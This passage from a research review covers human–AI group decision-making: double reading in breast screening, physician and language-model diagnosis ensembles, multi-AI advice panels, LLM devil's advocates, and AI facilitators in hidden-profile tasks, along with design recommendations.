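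Other designs give up independence by showing the second reader what the first one marked. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when an AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. This AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists. Second readers corrected its mistakes more often than they corrected equally wrong human readings, but not often enough to make up the difference. The study had no condition with independent second readings, so it cannot show how much seeing the marks affected the final decisions.

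### Combining physicians and language models

Agreement is more informative about a diagnosis than about a yes/no question. Two people who are both wrong about a yes/no question must agree, but a case can have thousands of possible diagnoses, so two wrong ones usually differ. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used this to combine physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases.

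Each physician or model could give a ranked list of diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on accuracy in a separate set of cases. For example, suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot and then heart failure. With equal weights, the clot wins with 1.5 points.

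Combinations of physicians and models were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even a single physician improved the results of models that were better than most physicians, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model's list of five diagnoses left out the correct one, an individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong.

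The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are much weaker than models from late 2026, so physicians may now have fewer AI mistakes to correct. The cases were also written summaries chosen partly for their educational value. Zöller and colleagues consider the measured gains an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

### Several AIs advising one person

If separate opinions help, collecting them from several AIs may be cheaper. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advice from different numbers of AIs with 348 people who predicted incomes, reoffending or whether someone would want a second date. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs and gave a final answer. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right on 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote the explanation that came with its advice.

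Three AIs led to better decisions than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, accuracy rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Agreement among the AIs strongly influenced people, even when the AIs were wrong. The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when two or all three of the AIs on a panel were wrong.

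| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

People also became more confident when the panel was unanimous and less confident when it was split. On the income task, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice. Some of this change was reasonable, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. But their agreement was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because they had all learned from the same 500 examples.

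Together, the experiment and the overlap that Zöller and colleagues found between models' mistakes suggest that several AIs are a poor substitute for several people, although the experiment did not compare AI panels with groups of people. One person still has to catch any mistake that the AIs share, and the AIs' agreement makes that person less likely to catch it.

### What people lose by not talking

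Voters can only choose among answers they already have, and they cannot pool facts that each holds privately. The quiz teams, by contrast, sometimes worked out a correct answer that neither they nor their AI helpers had given at first.

A vote also produces a decision without shared reasons. Suppose a parole board should release a prisoner only if the risk of reoffending is low and the prisoner has somewhere to live. One member doubts only the first condition, another doubts only the second, and the third thinks both are met. The board votes two to one against release, although a majority believes that each condition is met. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The members would probably discover the problem if they talked, but if they only voted, they could not give the prisoner a reason that most of them accept.

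Responsibility is also harder to share. Berger and colleagues point out that at least one person approves every decision in the tree, but when the first person agrees with the AI, nobody else looks at the case. This would not satisfy the EU's rule for remote biometric identification, which requires two people to confirm a match. The first person might also become less careful if they expect a second person to catch their mistakes, as some partners did in the Berlin experiments. The reanalysed data cannot show whether this would happen, because the participants did not know that anyone would use their answers in a tree.

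People can recover some of these benefits by answering separately and then discussing only their disagreements, as the readers in Warren's study did. Mistakes that the first person and the AI share would still go unnoticed. In the worked example, these make up 6% of all cases if errors are independent and about 12% at a kappa of 0.3.

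## What should an AI aid do differently when it serves a group?

An AI aid for one person usually proposes an answer. An aid for a group can also intervene in the discussion, by objecting to an answer that members accept too quickly, asking a quiet member to speak, or summarising what everyone has said. These aids have sometimes made groups more accurate, but the gains have been uneven, and some people felt worse about their group even when the aid had helped it. None of the experiments below included people working alone with the same aid, so they can show how to improve a group that uses AI, but not whether that group would then do better than an individual.

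### Arguing against the AI

A devil's advocate argues against an opinion to test it, whether or not they believe the objection. Groups sometimes give a member this role, but people can be unconvincing when they argue for views they don't hold, and they may worry about how the others will see them. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, gave the role to a language model instead. Their 2023 experiment had found more over-reliance in groups than in individuals, and they wanted to know whether objections would reduce it.

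The task was again to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. This time the recommendations came from RiskComp, a model that the researchers had trained on data that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. On test data, RiskComp was right in 66% of all cases but only 48% of cases from the excluded group.

Participants had little chance to notice this weakness. None of their eight practice cases came from the missing subgroup, and RiskComp was right on six of them. Each group then judged eight cases, including two from the subgroup. In the pool that supplied these cases, RiskComp was right on 37.5% of the subgroup and 62.5% of the other defendants, or about 56% on average. That is almost the same as COMPAS's accuracy in 2023, but well below the 75% participants had just seen in the practice cases.

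In all, 350 people in 120 groups completed the experiment, and each group started with three members. Members first made a private prediction, then saw RiskComp's prediction and discussed the case by text. Each member then made a final prediction, and the majority prediction became the group's decision.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Each version opposed either RiskComp's prediction or most members' initial view. Two versions gave three short objections once, at the start. The other two were interactive. They checked each chat message and replied only if the writer was analysing the case and the analysis supported the view they had to oppose. Each reply challenged the reasoning in a sentence or two.

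| Devil's advocate | Groups | Change compared with the 24 groups that had none |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the AI once | 28 | Followed correct recommendations more often, by 0.20 standard deviations (*p* = 0.062) |
| Opposed the AI interactively | 28 | More accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations (*p* = 0.047) |
| Opposed the majority once | 23 | No significant change |
| Opposed the majority interactively | 17 | No significant change |

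Chiang and colleagues report the gain in accuracy in standard deviations because groups judged different cases. A yes/no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the gain was at most about seven percentage points, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to about 13 points. Multiplying the *p*-value by four, to correct for testing four versions, gives 0.19. The result is promising but needs replication.

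If the gain is real, groups must have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because rejecting more advice from an AI this accurate would not have helped. This ability to discriminate would have to improve by about 12 points to raise accuracy by six. The experiment does not directly show the source of any gain, because the interactive objections did not significantly change reliance on either correct or wrong recommendations.

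### Where the objections fell short

The gain in accuracy came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had trained on. Groups needed more help with the subgroup missing from its training data, where most of its recommendations were wrong. Interactive objections seemed to reduce over-reliance for this subgroup, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Each group judged only two defendants from the subgroup, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

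The language model also had no basis for objecting more strongly in those cases, because its instructions contained the defendant's profile and RiskComp's prediction but nothing about the training data. One of its objections was the question "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was the right question, but no one could answer it from the profile. Chiang and colleagues suggest telling the devil's advocate how developers trained the AI, so that it can warn a group about kinds of cases unfamiliar to the AI.

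Opposing the majority may have failed because the language model's arguments were weak, or because criticism made members less confident and less willing to talk. The model's interactive objections led to shorter discussions when they targeted the majority than when they targeted the AI. Opposing the majority could also increase over-reliance in groups that had avoided it, because when most members had already rejected a wrong recommendation, the model had to argue for the AI's answer.

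The software sometimes repeated itself, asked about facts that the profile did not contain, or replied after the conversation had moved on. One participant suggested ignoring it, saying "Let the devil dance by its own".

### The social cost of disagreement

The groups that faced interactive objections to the AI were the most accurate of the five sets, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They gave themselves an average of 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 where the software opposed the AI only once. They also found their teammates' information less useful than people without a devil's advocate did (3.82 against 4.41). They wrote about 200 more words per group, and Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant debate made the discussion uncomfortable. An organisation that chose an aid by asking people how well they had done might have rejected the one that led to the most accurate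 decisions.

These ratings covered the whole session, so they do not show whether groups were less confident when they overturned a particular recommendation. They therefore neither support nor contradict the 2023 result on confidence.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between performance and experience. The researchers placed 905 people in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI teammates with human names. They did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI, and participants correctly identified only 31% of the AI teammates. Some of these AIs were supportive, while others were contrarian and kept questioning what the group said.

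In groups of two people and one contrarian AI, members reported psychological safety about two thirds of a standard deviation lower than in all-human groups. Psychological safety is the feeling that one can speak up or take a risk without suffering for it. Independent raters also rated the quality of the discussions 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive AI improved the rated quality of discussion but did not reliably change psychological safety.

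One of the three tasks was to rank objects by their usefulness for surviving a crash landing in the cold. Participants ranked them alone before the discussion and again afterwards. Those who talked with another person and a contrarian AI moved closer to the experts' ranking than people in all-human groups did, by about 0.85 standard deviations. People with two supportive AI teammates also improved more than those in all-human groups, so the AIs may have helped by giving good survival advice rather than by disagreeing. Contrarian AIs produced no reliable gain on the other tasks, an ethical dilemma and a film plot.

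Objections can also make a discussion more pleasant. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could supposedly withhold part of the junior's pay. The instructions led seniors to favour a safe option and juniors a bolder one. Each group made one decision without AI and another with a GPT-4o-based devil's advocate that questioned the majority view about every eight messages.

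With the devil's advocate, both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with how the group decided and with the decision itself. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. Juniors' psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this change was not significant. One junior explained the appeal by saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion".

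Each of these groups had a member who disagreed with the rest and had something to lose by saying so. The objections supported that person, which may be why people liked them more than participants in the 2024 experiment did. However, the groups' decisions had no right answer, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether the objections also improved them.

### A facilitator that does not know the answer

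A facilitator helps a group with its discussion without arguing for an answer. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI in this role with 414 people in 138 groups of three. Each group chose the best of three candidates for a university post in a hidden-profile task.

Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or publications, with ratings of average, good or exceptional. Everyone saw four of these attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. The instructions said that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, but each member's information pointed to a different person:

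| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate A was the best by only a small margin, so a group that left out one of A's exceptional ratings could easily reach a tie or choose someone else.

A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, the AI wrote privately to each member, and in the rest it wrote to the whole group. It could do three things:

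- summarise which attributes members had mentioned for each candidate
- nudge someone who had said little, or who had not named any specific attributes
- object to an emerging agreement by making the case for another candidate

The software decided when to speak as follows:

1. It checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds.
2. If it found one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each of the three actions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
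3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message of no more than 75 words.
4. If someone posted while it was writing, the software discarded the message and started again with the new conversation.

Under the scoring instructions, a summary scored higher when members were discussing several topics at once or repeating themselves. A nudge scored higher when someone had not spoken in the last eight to ten messages, and an objection scored higher when all three members agreed quickly without considering alternatives. An action scored lower if the facilitator had recently taken it. Nearly everyone saw a summary. In the groups with shared messages, 76% of people saw an objection and 59% saw a nudge, compared with 56% and 22% of those with private messages.

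Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed unanimously on the best candidate. With a facilitator that sent private messages, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did, and the result was the same when the messages were shared. The *p*-value was 0.022 for each version and 0.009 for the two combined.

The facilitator was not given the candidates' ratings, but in the shared version its instructions listed which member held which private attributes, information a meeting assistant in an ordinary workplace would rarely have. Its summaries also counted the exceptional ratings that members had mentioned, and members needed that count to find the best candidate. The experiment tested all three kinds of message together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

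Córdova and colleagues also excluded 48 groups, about a quarter of those that started, mostly because a member had not cast a final vote. Their preregistered plan called for these exclusions, but the results cover only groups that stayed together to the end.

### Sharing more or agreeing more

Members of unfacilitated groups mentioned an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate. This rose significantly to 2.3 with shared facilitation, but only to 1.9 with private facilitation. Private facilitation was just as successful as shared facilitation, so sharing more facts cannot fully explain why facilitation helped.

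For each member, the researchers checked whether the available facts, including any that others had mentioned, clearly favoured the best candidate by the end of the discussion. Combining their categories gives the following rates of unanimous correct votes:

| Members whose facts favoured the best candidate | No facilitator | Private messages | Shared messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 6 of 28 groups (21%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 10 of 23 (43%) |
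| Two or three | 9 of 18 groups (50%) | 11 of 13 (85%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |

Facilitated groups did better in both rows. Two or three members were well informed in 13 groups with private messages and 18 groups without a facilitator, yet more of the 13 than of the 18 agreed on the right candidate. The comparison is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and facilitation influenced which row a group ended up in.

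Part of the gain may have come from members becoming more willing to agree. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and each of them then received a $1.50 bonus. If only two members favored the best candidate, a facilitator could raise the score by persuading the third to join them. Facilitated groups sent nearly 60% more messages expressing agreement, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. The main result therefore combines better choices with more complete agreement, and counting majority votes would help to separate the two.

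This matters for groups that receive AI recommendations, because pressure to agree is a suspected cause of over-reliance in the 2023 experiment. An aid that helps members resolve disagreements would do harm if they agreed on a wrong recommendation from the AI. The AI in this hiring task made no recommendation, so members could not over-rely on one.

### More facts without better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger but less successful experiment. In it, 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Members held different subsets of 30 facts about weather, transport and other matters.

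Some groups had no help, while others saw a single reminder to share information. The rest had either a person or GPT-4o as a facilitator. The facilitators had no facts about the cities and were told to make sure that everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39% of the groups without help. The AI addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Neither the single reminder nor the human facilitators significantly increased the number of facts mentioned.

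The additional facts did not lead to better choices. The best city was chosen by 23% of groups with the AI facilitator and 31% of groups without help, but this difference was not significant. The range for the effect of AI facilitation, calculated from these rates, runs from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about six, so the experiment is reasonable evidence against a gain as large as the 24 points in the hiring task.

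Alsobay and colleagues also calculated which city each group would have chosen by counting the positive and negative facts its members mentioned. Of the groups with AI facilitation, 63% would have picked the best city this way, but only 23% actually did. Their remaining errors therefore came mostly from how they used the facts they had shared.

Several differences could explain why facilitation helped in one experiment and not in the other:

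| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Three | Five |
| Members' first information | Favoured three different candidates | Favoured the same wrong city |
| How to identify the best option | Count the exceptional ratings | Weigh advantages and drawbacks |
| When the AI wrote | When a message seemed helpful enough | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addressed it |
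| Objections to agreement | Yes | No |
| Payment | Bonus for a unanimous right answer | Same for everyone |

Members' first preferences are a likely cause. In the city task, everyone began with information that favoured the same wrong city, so nobody had an obvious reason to question it. Facts about that city were also more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the best city. In the hiring task, one member's information favoured the right candidate from the start, and that person could show the others why by counting ratings. Earlier experiments without AI also found that groups do best when someone can demonstrate the right answer.

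A group that has just seen a wrong AI recommendation is more like the groups in the city task, because all its members may start with the same wrong answer in mind. Asking everyone to contribute may then not be enough, and the group may also need a direct objection to the AI's answer.

### Private and shared messages

Groups were equally successful in the hiring task with private and shared facilitation, although with 46 groups in each condition, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points in either direction. People preferred shared facilitation, rating it higher on all eight questions about the facilitator, and seven of the differences were significant. The largest difference was in how much people felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some people who received private messages disliked not knowing what the AI had told the others.

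Private messages may still suit some purposes. According to Córdova and colleagues, an experiment by Do and colleagues (2022) found that private nudges worked better than public ones. Public nudges can also embarrass people. In the city task, the AI named quiet members in front of everyone, and one participant said it felt "like it singled me out". A designer could send summaries to the whole group and nudges only to the person concerned.

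*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which private messages to the AI had an unexpected drawback. The 96 participants worked in groups of three seniors and one junior. In half of the groups, the AI acted as a devil's advocate and made only its own objections. These groups' scores match those of Lee and colleagues so closely that they are probably the same 12 groups. In the other half, juniors could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and presented as its own opinion. The seniors did not know about this feature.

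The private channel was meant to let juniors disagree safely, but they felt less safe with it. Their average psychological safety was 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 without AI and 4.08 when the AI made only its own objections. They were also less satisfied with how the group decided. In interviews, juniors said that the others had overlooked their reworded opinions, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Only 12 juniors used the channel, but their experience suggests a trade-off, because the AI hid who disagreed but also made the disagreement easier to dismiss.

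### Making the AI a member of the group

An AI can also join a group as a member with its own information. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) compared 81 teams (215 people) on another hidden-profile task. Some teams had only human members. The others worked with an AI based on ChatGPT, which had either centralised knowledge of the task or, like the people, only part of the information.

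Teams with an AI made more accurate decisions than human teams when the AI had centralised knowledge, but not when it had partial knowledge. Teams whose AI had partial knowledge also mistrusted it more and were more critical of it. This suggests that much of the benefit came from the AI's information, not simply from having another participant.

The result provides little evidence about over-reliance, because people do well by listening to an AI that has the fullest information, even if they check very little. It is harder to recognise when the AI's information is incomplete. Some suspicion of an AI with partial knowledge may have been reasonable, but these teams also failed to make good use of what it knew.

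Chiang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Zheng and colleagues that went further by letting an AI discuss and vote on equal terms with people. Its human teammates still treated it as a secondary member because it could not take part fully in the group's interactions.

Giving the AI a vote could still change many results. Suppose three people see a wrong recommendation and vote independently, each rejecting it as often as individuals did in 2023 (47% of the time). At least two of them reject it in about 45% of cases, which is enough to overturn it. If the AI also votes for its recommendation, they overturn it only when all three reject it, in about 10% of cases. The vote is tied at two against two in another 35%. The AI then influences the result both through its advice and through its vote.

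Equal votes also make little sense when accuracy differs greatly. If voters' errors are independent and the answers "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, the most accurate rule gives each voter this weight:

weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is how often the voter is right. An AI that is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and a person who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The AI should therefore outvote three such people, but not four. An AI that was right 60% of the time would get the same weight as each person. The rule does not apply when people have seen the AI's answer before voting, because their errors are then likely to overlap with the AI's.

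The best role for an AI may also depend on its accuracy. Lee and colleagues cite research by Ma and colleagues (2024) in which high-performing AIs worked well as recommenders in group discussions, while lower-performing ones worked better as analysts. An analyst can point out relevant facts without giving the group an answer to adopt when it can't agree.

### Which design choices have evidence behind them

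Designers could also borrow methods from research on individuals. Chiang and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that cognitive forcing measures, which make people think before they accept an AI's answer, reduced over-reliance among people working alone. In the 2024 experiment, every group member made a private prediction before seeing RiskComp's, which may have had a similar effect. But all five sets of groups did this, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

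In the table, "tested on groups" means that researchers compared the options in groups or tried an arrangement with them, whether or not it worked. "Apparently untested" means that no published experiment seems to have examined the choice directly.

| Question | Design choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When does advice appear? | Before or after the group discusses the case | Tested on groups, but only seven of them (Natali and colleagues) |
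| | After a step that makes people think for themselves | Tested on individuals only (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| When does a facilitator speak? | On a fixed schedule or when the discussion seems to need it | Each tested on groups, but the comparison is apparently untested |
| Who sees it? | A facilitator's messages go to one member or to everyone | Tested on groups (Córdova and colleagues) |
| | Only one member sees the AI recommendation | Apparently untested |
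| What does it challenge? | The AI recommendation or the majority's view | Tested on groups (Chiang and colleagues) |
| | Recommendations on cases unlike the AI's training data | Apparently untested |
| Who breaks ties? | A second person, when one person and the AI disagree | Tested on individuals only, by combining their separate answers (Berger and colleagues) |
| | Two people together, when a person and the AI disagree | Tested on pairs of breast-screening readers (Warren and colleagues) |
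| | The AI, when group members disagree | Apparently untested as a rule, although some 2023 groups chose to do this |
| Does the AI vote? | The AI has the same vote as each person | Tested on groups (Zheng and colleagues) |
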